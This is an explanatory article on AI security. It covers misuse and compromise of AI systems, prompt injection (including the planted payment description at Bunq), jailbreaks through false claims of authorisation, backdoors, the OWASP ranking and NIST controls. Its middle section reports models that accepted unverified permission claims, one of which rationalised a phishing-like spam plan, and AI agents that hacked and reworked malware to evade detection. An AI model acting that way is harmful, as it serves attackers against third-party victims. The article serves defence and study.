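# Securing AI systems against misuse and attack: the AI security manager's job and the design of guardrails

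## What is an AI system being protected from?

AI security is the work of stopping people from using AI systems to do serious harm, and of stopping attackers from turning those systems against their owners. An AI system is a trained model together with the software, data, tools and accounts through which people use it. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models, which take in text (and often images) and write a continuation.

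The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. AI security covers only malicious use and malfunctions that somebody causes on purpose. An assistant that misreads a bank statement has a security problem if a line planted by a fraudster caused the error, and a reliability problem if the error was accidental, though the customer may see the same wrong answer.

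### A request's path through a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant in its app that reads account records, answers questions about them and can issue refunds. Real banks already have similar products. The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) describes a British bank's assistant that sets up savings transfers and organises bill payments when a customer asks by voice or text. The bank's earlier AI tools only analysed data and answered questions. The assistant in our example is an agent because it can act. An agent is a model that acts in steps through tools, such as email, a browser or, here, the bank's refund system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use in its own product or work. It pays for access to a model from a developer, the organisation that trained it.

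A customer writes that a railway company has charged her twice for one ticket and asks for a refund. Her request then goes through the following steps.

1. She has signed in to the app, which ties the request to her account and its permissions. The bank's software has a credential of its own, an API key: a secret string that identifies the bank to the developer's service and determines who pays.
2. The software begins with a system prompt, the bank's standing instructions to the model. These might restrict it to banking questions and tell it to pass any refund above £50 to a member of staff.
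3. It adds the customer's text, usually with the earlier part of the conversation.
4. It retrieves documents that may bear on the question, such as her recent transactions and the bank's refund policy, and adds those.
5. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and writes a continuation.
6. The continuation may be a tool call, a line that the bank's software treats as a command: look up this payment, refund that one. The software carries it out, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. This can go round several times. Lloyds Banking Group's planned assistant, as FF News describes it, will break a request down, plan actions and use tools, for instance by turning a plain question into code that searches transactions.
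7. The output goes back to the customer's screen.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's catalogue of attacks on AI, traces many weaknesses of such applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command. The bank's software can label each piece of text with its source, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

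A guardrail is any control in or around a model that limits what it says or does, and the bank can put one at almost any point on this path. Guardrails vary in how hard they are to bypass. The £50 limit in the system prompt is only an instruction to the model, and clever wording might get round it. The same limit in the refund software holds whatever the model writes. One common guardrail is a classifier, a model that reads text or another model's internal signals and scores how likely they are to break a rule. The operator picks the score above which it blocks. Every classifier makes mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a guardrail wrongly flags or blocks. If the assistant gets 50,000 harmless messages a day, a guardrail with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags or blocks 500 of them.

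### Misuse and compromise

Misuse occurs when an AI system's own user uses it to do harm, such as fraud, hacking or weapons work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a clear case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it had disrupted. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and to support intrusions. They targeted roughly fifty organisations. Nobody had tampered with Claude, which was doing what its users wanted, and the victims were third parties. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring.

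When a model refuses a request, the user may try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to someone working on a long project.

Compromise is an attack on the AI system itself that makes it leak, misbehave or fall into the wrong hands. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report an example that closely resembles the imaginary bank. Bunq is a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Their security firm, Blue41, found that a stranger could send a customer €0.02 with instructions written into the payment description. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, the description went to the model with the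 rest of the data, and the assistant could then deliver a phishing message, a fraudulent message that appears to come from a trusted sender. The stranger needed no access to the customer's phone. This was a test, and the account comes from the firm that Bunq worked with. It is evidence that the attack was possible, but it doesn't show whether criminals had used it.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions and which overlaps with jailbreaking. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but often the victim of planted instructions, so vetting customers carefully does not protect a bank against text that strangers can attach to a payment.

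The two categories overlap. A customer who talks the bank's assistant into a refund the bank does not owe is using the system to commit fraud and also making it misbehave. In the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, working for a month entirely on API keys that other people had left exposed. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some of them showing people's political opinions. The key owners' AI accounts had been compromised, and the developer's model, Claude, was being misused for hacking. In such cases, an owner has to notice the theft and cancel the key, while the developer has to recognise an attack in traffic that seems to come from a customer in good standing. Anthropic lists this cover among the thief's gains, along with the key's resale value and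 free computing.

Stolen access can do damage even when nobody knows what the thief's requests were for. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an intruder with a hijacked cloud identity sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, before the service's rate limits took effect. Many of the requests seemed to come from the intruder's own customers, who were in effect buying somebody else's AI service. The account's owner faced a possible bill for all the requests. There may also have been misuse, depending on what those customers were asking for.

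### What the bank has to protect, and from whom

The most obvious thing to protect is money, because the assistant can issue refunds and anyone who controls its tool calls can take money out of the bank, up to whatever limit the refund software enforces. The account records matter nearly as much, since a list of payments can reveal a person's illnesses, debts and politics. The customer's trust in what the assistant tells her also needs protection. The attack on Bunq's assistant worked without a refund tool because people believe messages inside their own banking app.

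Other assets are easier to forget, including the API key and the bill for its use, the system prompt, and the availability of the service, which customers need to be working when they have lost a card. The bank would be unwise to count on keeping the system prompt secret. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

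Banks seem to draw the sharpest line between reading and acting. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup bars outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or making transactions there, but lets customers grant certain providers limited, read-only access. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. These rules apply to customers' outside agents, not the banks' own assistants. Safety may not be the only motive, since US banks have also told regulators that such agents could move idle deposits to better-paying products. But the worry about who is liable when an agent sends a payment applies equally to an assistant the bank built.

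Four kinds of people are in a position to attack the imaginary bank's assistant.

| Attacker | What they control | What they might try |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The text typed into the app | Argue the assistant into an undue refund or into showing another person's records; jailbreak it for help with something unrelated to banking |
| Outsider who writes to it | Material the assistant will read: a payment description, an emailed complaint, a web page | Plant instructions that mislead the customer, leak her data or trigger a tool call |
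| Insider | The system prompt, refund limits, stored conversations, API keys | Raise a limit for an accomplice, copy conversations, pass on a key |
| Supplier | The model, or the software that connects it to the bank | Deliver a component with a hidden fault, or lose the bank's credentials in a break-in of its own |

The rows overlap more than they appear to. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control (queries, outside resources, training data or the model itself) rather than by job title, which is probably safer. For example, a customer who pays a penny into her own account from another bank can write both the question to the assistant and one of the records it will consult.

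An honest supplier can also be dangerous if an attacker compromises it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment to obtain the vendor's working keys for several model providers, then used them against the vendor and unrelated targets. A dishonest supplier can sell a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase triggers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have found backdoors that persist even after the buyer trains the model further.

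### Developer and deployer

One company can be both developer and deployer, for example by training a model and selling its own chat product built on it. More often, different companies do the two jobs. Starling's two earlier tools ran on Google's Gemini models, and the bank keeps the new assistant's data within its Google Cloud environment, as The Next Web reports. Neither company in such an arrangement can secure the whole system alone, because each controls parts that the other cannot change.

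The developer controls the weights. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers over the traffic that passes through its service, and close accounts. It can also notice a pattern that spans many customers, each of whom would see only part of it. It cannot tell whether the railway charged this customer twice, or whether a £400 refund is normal at this bank. It does not control which records the bank feeds to the model or which tools the model can call.

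The deployer controls all of that. The bank knows its customers, decides what the assistant may read, and can require a member of staff to approve a payment. But it usually cannot repair the model. If someone discovers a jailbreak that works on the underlying model, the bank and every other business using that model must build defences around it or wait for the developer to act. Vassilev and colleagues point out that deployment also creates risk, because connecting a model to an application can expose data the model could not reach before.

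When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, retrain it and run it on their own machines. This gives deployers more control, but it also lets people retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't stop them by closing their accounts.

In Bunq's case, a developer can try to train a model to be better at ignoring commands inside a payment description, but only the bank can decide whether text from strangers should reach the model and what the assistant can do after reading it.

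## What do records of real misuse and attacks show?

Blue41's test of Bunq's assistant showed that a stranger's payment could carry an attack, but a bank deciding where to spend its security budget also needs to know how often such attacks happen. The broadest attempt to count them comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers products built on large language models. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone, but for the August 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents.

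### OWASP's ranking

The software security company ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project then built classifiers, which found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records (86%) by type of risk. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry when it differed greatly from the practitioners' views, but they didn't want one noisy year to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the resulting order and the changes since 2025.

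| 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the application's builder did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or component carries a fault or has a saboteur's changes in it | 3 |
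| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or slows the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A false but credible answer leads to a bad decision or action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The system prompt or other background material leaks | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index from which the system retrieves documents is faulty or open to tampering | 8 |
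| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

OWASP's first entry also covers overriding instructions that users type themselves, so it takes in jailbreaks as well as planted text.

The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top by incidents. Much of this is a reliability problem, since a model can invent a software flaw and waste an engineer's time without any attacker being involved. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

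Prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' opinions, but the weighting alone doesn't obviously explain how it stayed there. If OWASP had simply taken a weighted average of positions, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents, would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement between vote and data, would presumably have scored about 2 and ranked first. So the calculation must use something finer than positions, such as the size of each entry's lead in the vote.

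### Is prompt injection overrated?

OWASP attributes the small number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the project argues that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. If so, the incident count understates the risk.

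This explanation may well be true, but it would fit almost any count, since many incidents could be taken as evidence that injection is dangerous and few as evidence that the defences are working. It does make one testable prediction, which is that organisations with weak defences should be suffering a lot of successful injections. OWASP's pooled records can't test this because they don't separate careful organisations from careless ones. The count might also be low because someone filing a report may record a leak of customer data only as a leak, whatever caused it, and because a victim may never learn why an assistant misbehaved.

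In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. Most followed a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Some tried to manipulate a reputation or disrupt whatever model read them, while others told AI systems to leave the site's content alone or tried to detect AI visitors. In 5,200 controlled experiments with 13 models, smaller models reading a page as plain text followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time. Compliance fell when the models received the page with its structure intact.

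Google ran a similar search on Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It looked for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. According to SecurityWeek, the search found pranks, search-engine manipulation and helpful guidance for AI visitors, along with some malicious attacks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a page count, that could mean dozens of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which did its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

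These results give the sceptic considerable support. Most planted instructions are crude, many are not attacks, and models usually ignore them. But OWASP's explanation also partly predicts the low compliance, if it results from developers' work on making models resistant. Both searches covered public web pages, where an attacker has to hope that the right AI system comes along. Common Crawl skips sites with login walls, which excludes most social media, and no crawler can access emails or payment descriptions, so neither study would include an attack like the one on Bunq's assistant.

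Nobody has documented a wave of successful prompt injections, but that doesn't mean a bank can relax. Forcepoint's researchers note that the damage depends on what the AI can do. A browser assistant that only summarises pages is a low-risk target, while an agent that can send payments is a valuable one. A failure rate of a few per cent might be tolerable in the browser assistant but ruinous in the payment agent. OWASP advises building systems in which a fooled model can do little harm, which makes sense however one interprets the incident count.

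### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

For *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, collected prompt histories and related files from hackers' use of AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These tools leave the files on the computers where people run them. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the files online by accident and had mostly used closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

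Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model went ahead. Talos found no sophisticated tricks for getting past the guardrails. Some users claimed to own the target, while others described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One operator stored a blanket authorisation in the tool's memory so that it applied to every later session.

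In the clearest case, which involved spam, an operator wanted to send "account update" emails to huge lists of addresses to learn which were still active. The model responded that shoppers on one list had never signed up for the service and that the plan was close to phishing. The operator replied that these were old users of the site. The model treated this as true without checking it, wrote that there was no longer an ethical question, and supplied its own explanation for why the lists bore other companies' names.

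Guardrails had mixed results in the cases Talos describes, although Talos concludes that they accomplished little when they engaged at all. A person with little programming knowledge got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, apparently using nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model delivered the basic tool before the real purpose became clear, but then it pushed back, and the operator had to keep arguing to get anything repaired. Another model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, although short claims such as "my own server" worked in other conversations with the same operator. A Spanish-speaking actor who met refusals while probing apps on the messaging service Telegram switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual training to refuse, and the AI agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

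Attacks could still fail when the AI complied. In one operation, the AI tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none of them worked. In another, it carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions and found a way to access recordings from live surveillance cameras, but it failed to take over the server behind them. Talos found that skilled operators got far more out of the models than novices did.

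Talos doesn't report how many logs or operators it studied, or how often models refused, so "most" can't be turned into a rate that a developer could compare with its own tests. The sample also includes only people who carelessly left their files exposed, and more disciplined attackers may work differently. Some of the users were probably honest. One workspace contained the rules and payment tiers of a real bug bounty, and Talos judged its owner to be a legitimate researcher. This matters for the main finding because an honest security tester would also simply claim to have permission.

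### What the AI companies report

Since 2024, several AI developers have published accounts of misuse they found on their own services. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source hacking tools. Claude then ran commands itself, read the results and chose what to try next. The operation broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The training company AI CERTs says the AI carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but notes that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation.

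That objection is fair, since the main evidence is in Anthropic's own logs. The 90% is also a share of steps, which is a poor measure of the share of skill, because hundreds of routine scans would outweigh the single decision about whom to attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, supports the narrower claim that the operation was new in how the group chained ordinary techniques together with little human involvement. It counted 30 techniques in the operation, fewer than several of the actors it rated low-risk had used.

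By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One Russian-speaking espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

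OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's espionage report, gave a much calmer account. It counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024 and said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster, without gaining new offensive capability. The two reports are compatible, because an operation can use familiar techniques throughout and still need far fewer people. OpenAI's statement is also now out of date. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reports that Google's threat team has since identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that the team believes AI helped to develop.

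Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall.

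The main finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but the figures cover only the banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to classify. The report acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score adds up points for the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score high without a known victim. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but a rising average does not mean that more attacks succeeded. The score also draws on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, and outsiders can't recalculate it from anonymised data.

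In misuse other than hacking, it can be hard to tell how much AI contributed. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. But much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

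### Missing cases

A company's threat report can contain only the misuse that the company noticed. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted every case in its September 2026 report, but this is not evidence of a high detection rate. Disruption can also come late, as it did for the activist who used stolen keys for a month. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

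Even a developer that watches closely for misuse may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different companies' models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam network that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

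Downloaded models leave a larger gap in the records because the people who run them send no requests to the developer. Talos learned that the Spanish-speaking actor had changed models only because it had the actor's files. Other attackers use hosted copies of freely available models. Google found malware in live operations that used a model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to write its commands as it ran. Those requests would not appear in the big developers' traffic. No count comparable to the 832 banned accounts exists for this kind of use, and a fall in misuse at the large companies could mean that attackers had moved elsewhere.

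The companies also have more reason to publish a dramatic case, which advertises a model's power and the vigilance of the people guarding it, than a case they missed for months. Anthropic reports that none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Those models' safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the company may have failed to spot some of them, and outsiders do not have the logs to find out.

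## How does this work differ from general cybersecurity?

Any security team would recognise many of the incidents in those records. A bank that already finds and cancels leaked credentials can deal with exposed API keys and hijacked cloud identities. Blue41's test payment to Bunq is harder to classify, because the sender stole no password and ran no malicious code, and all the bank's software may have worked as its programmers intended.

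### Text that can act as an instruction

Prompt injection most resembles an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which most software queries its databases. Suppose the bank's website has a box where a customer can search her payments by payee. Badly written software builds the query by pasting whatever she types between quotation marks in a line of SQL: find this customer's payments where the payee is "railway". If someone types a quotation mark, it closes the quoted text early, and the database treats the rest of what they typed as part of the command. They could use this to widen the search to every customer's payments.

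A parameterised query prevents this. The software first sends the command with an empty slot for the payee's name, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the customer's text. That text arrives separately and can only fill the slot. If it contains a quotation mark and a command, the database searches for a payee with that name and finds none. This works for every possible input, including those nobody has anticipated.

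A language model has no first step that separates instructions from data. It calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, and any earlier token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but in his view all of these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one itself.

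David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous, whereas Vassilev and colleagues describe the two flaws as similar. They disagree less than it seems. The flaws work alike, but only SQL injection has a fix, and David C worries that experienced web developers will assume prompt injection has one too.

David C would rather designers thought of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. A bank's assistant, for example, can read a customer's records and issue refunds. A stranger can do neither, but might get the assistant to do so by putting instructions in a payment description. In conventional software, engineers can fix this problem, for instance by making the program check whose authority each request carries. A model cannot reliably tell whose words it is acting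 on. David C therefore advises designers to limit what a fooled model can do, using ordinary code that the model cannot override. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may be a poor use for a language model.

SQL injection became known in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web depended on databases and few sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears that AI applications will go through a similar wave of breaches. They may fare even worse, because SQL injection already had a fix that web developers were slow to adopt.

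### Fixes that only lower a failure rate

When a programmer fixes a conventional flaw, such as a missing check on who may open an account page, the request that exploited it stops working and will keep failing until someone changes the code. A model has no equivalent line of code to fix. Its developer can instead adjust its weights by training it on examples of the attack paired with the right response. The attack then succeeds less often, but it may still work with different wording or on the hundredth try.

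Suppose a given type of planted instruction succeeds with probability p, and an attacker makes n independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, a hundred attempts give less than a 10% chance, but a thousand bring it back to 63%. Those thousand attempts would cost €20 at two cents a payment, as in the test at Bunq, though a bank should notice so many small payments from one stranger.

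Real attempts to attack a model are not independent, because an attacker who sees the results will improve the wording, and repeating a prompt that has already failed may never work. An average failure rate can also be misleading because the attacker chooses the prompts. A model that resists 99.9% of test prompts may fail every time on the other 0.1%.

There are theoretical reasons to expect some failures to remain. Cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no such proofs exist for commonly used machine learning methods. They cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. An attacker still has to find the prompt, so Vassilev and colleagues consider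 testing worthwhile because it can demand more effort than many attackers are willing to make. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that published their taxonomy, has since announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents its own proof as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems.

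Tracking flaws as "open" or "closed" suits AI systems poorly. A security team needs to measure the failure rate before and after a fix and decide what rate is acceptable. It also has to measure again when something else changes. In an outline of security controls for predictive AI (systems that score or classify), NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a model behaves.

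### Attackers with valid accounts

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by whether they violate confidentiality (exposing secrets), integrity (making a system do the wrong thing) or availability (putting it out of action). For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues keep these categories, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, and add misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's use. They needed the extra category because a jailbreak can leave the owner's data safe and the service running normally for everyone else, yet still harm someone who has never used the system, such as a fraud victim.

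Access control offers limited protection against misuse of an AI service. It determines who may use a function, but every customer may use the main one, sending text to the model. An engineer looking for flaws in her own company's software uses the same permission as a criminal looking for flaws in somebody else's. The provider therefore has to judge what a request is for, often from the text alone, which is why false claims of authorisation worked as well as they did in the logs that Cisco Talos collected.

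This difference separates AI security from network security more than from security work in general. Bank fraud teams have always dealt with criminals who hold real accounts and have passed identity checks, and email companies have long closed the accounts of paying spammers. Vetting customers, watching for abuse and banning offenders are familiar methods. But a fraud team mostly looks for a limited set of abuses in structured payment records, while the provider of a general-purpose model has to look for hacking, fraud, weapons work and much else in free text, in any language its customers write.

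### Rules about meaning

A firewall can block a connection by its address, and a virus scanner can recognise a file by its contents or behaviour, but a harmful answer from a model may share most of its sentences with a textbook. Blocking phrases doesn't work well, because people can reword them. David C makes this objection to phrase filters for prompt injection, and it applies equally to harmful requests.

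Somebody has to write the rules in terms of what the text means, and security engineers seldom know enough about the subject to do it. For example, a customer may ask a bank's assistant which transfers the bank holds back for checks. A shop owner whose supplier is waiting for money has a good reason to ask, but a money launderer would also want to know. A fraud specialist might let the assistant explain that checks exist and how long they take, but forbid it to reveal the amounts that trigger one. For requests about dangerous diseases, a biologist has to separate what undergraduates learn from the practical details that somebody trying to build a weapon would lack, and a rule that is too broad blocks nurses and students.

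The taxonomy does not address this problem. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the techniques for getting round restrictions are often the same whatever harm the restrictions are meant to prevent, so they can classify the techniques without specifying the harm. This suggests a sensible division of work. A specialist in jailbreaks can test whether a rule about viruses withstands attack without knowing virology, but can't tell whether it is the right rule. A classifier could score very well in testing and still enforce a rule that blocks the wrong things.

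### Stolen weights

A company can change a stolen password, cancel a stolen API key and rebuild an infected server from a clean backup, but an AI developer has no similar remedy for stolen model weights. The thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans and train away its refusals, as anyone can with a model whose weights the developer chose to publish.

Stolen model weights, like stolen medical records, cannot be taken back, so security teams already know the general problem. Weights are unusual because the thief gets a working tool that may have cost a great deal to build and can keep helping with new tasks, though it probably loses some of its value as better models appear. An incident plan that focuses on restoring service is of little use once someone has copied the weights, so most of the effort has to go into preventing the theft.

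A bank that rents its model through an API has no weights to lose. If it instead downloads a model and trains it further on customers' records, a thief who steals the weights could also get some customers' details, because models can memorise parts of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted artificial, easily recognised records in a model's training data and then got the model to reproduce them.

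### What carries over

The assistant also depends on accounts, servers, databases and networks, and attackers can attack these in the usual ways. NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI through a series of "overlays". An overlay is a selection of its controls, with changes and added guidance for a particular use. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, told organisations to expect controls largely similar to those for any other software.

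NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five uses: assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The subject is still artificial intelligence, but an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US government departments to call it "super intelligence".

The most detailed text so far is NIST's outline for predictive AI, released in January 2026. Its method is to match the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, work out which controls an organisation should already have, and adapt the controls to the AI system. The outline is written for organisations that already have an ordinary security programme. The table applies its guidance and David C's advice on logging to a system like the bank's assistant.

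| Practice | In any system | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every person and program has its own account | Training jobs, the running model and monitoring agents each have their own account, and none of them share |
| Least privilege | Each account can do only what its job needs | The same limit applies to models and agents, which can reach only particular datasets, files and machines |
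| Logging | Records let staff notice an attack and reconstruct it | Staff may also keep prompts, answers and tool calls, and look into failed calls, which can be an attacker's early attempts |
| Segmentation | Barriers between systems stop a break-in from spreading | Barriers also surround the model and its training data, and staff test whether its answers give that data away |
| Secure development | Developers think through threats and check outside components | Those checks extend to models, datasets and machine learning libraries |
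| Change control | Staff record the approved set-up and assess changes to it | The record includes the model and its data pipelines, and the assessment covers how the model behaves |

The principles in the middle column stay the same throughout. An engineer who has never worked with AI could do much of the work in the right-hand column, although testing whether a model leaks its training data takes some specialist knowledge.

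### Is AI security a separate discipline?

The outline is good evidence for the view that AI security is mostly ordinary security applied to a new component. NIST works through eleven controls as examples and leaves each requirement unchanged. It adds an explanation of how each control applies to AI, and for vulnerability scanning it also proposes when to scan, including after significant changes to the model. Five of the eleven are in the standard set NIST expects of an organisation with moderately sensitive systems. The other six go beyond that set but come from the same catalogue.

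NIST takes a similar approach in its *Cyber SI Profile*, which applies the agency's existing Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants about AI incidents, proposes work that includes updating the agency's existing guide to incident response. In TechTarget's *From security to trust*, Alan Osborne, head of security at the payments company Paysafe, likewise describes the change as a broader scope for the existing job.

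But all eleven examples concern predictive AI, and one of them would fail badly if a bank applied it to a chat assistant. To detect unauthorised commands, NIST suggests examining input for system commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection. David C warns against this comparison. Software can recognise a database command because SQL has a strict grammar, but no grammar covers every sentence that might change a language model's behaviour. The bank could implement this control and remain exposed to an attack like the one on Bunq's assistant.

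The overlay for generative AI may deal with this, and NIST has invited proposals for controls that its catalogue lacks. NIST had planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, but the project page, updated on 20 October, still lists the January outline as the latest draft. So far the approach has been tested in most detail on predictive systems, where several of the differences matter least.

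Other evidence suggests that the specialist part of the work is growing. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition of the taxonomy, which concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. The joint US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) builds on established incident practice but identifies new considerations, mainly because agents act on their own and the most advanced ones are skilled at hacking.

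The large research literature is not proof that practitioners need a new profession, because much of it concerns attacks that criminals may never bother with. Vassilev and colleagues draw on a paper titled "Real attackers don't compute gradients" to argue for protecting the whole system, including its software, networks and storage. The title refers to the mathematics behind many laboratory attacks. The two fields also developed partly together. Some of the earliest demonstrations of data poisoning, in 2006 and 2008, targeted security tools, namely a system for recognising computer worms and a spam filter.

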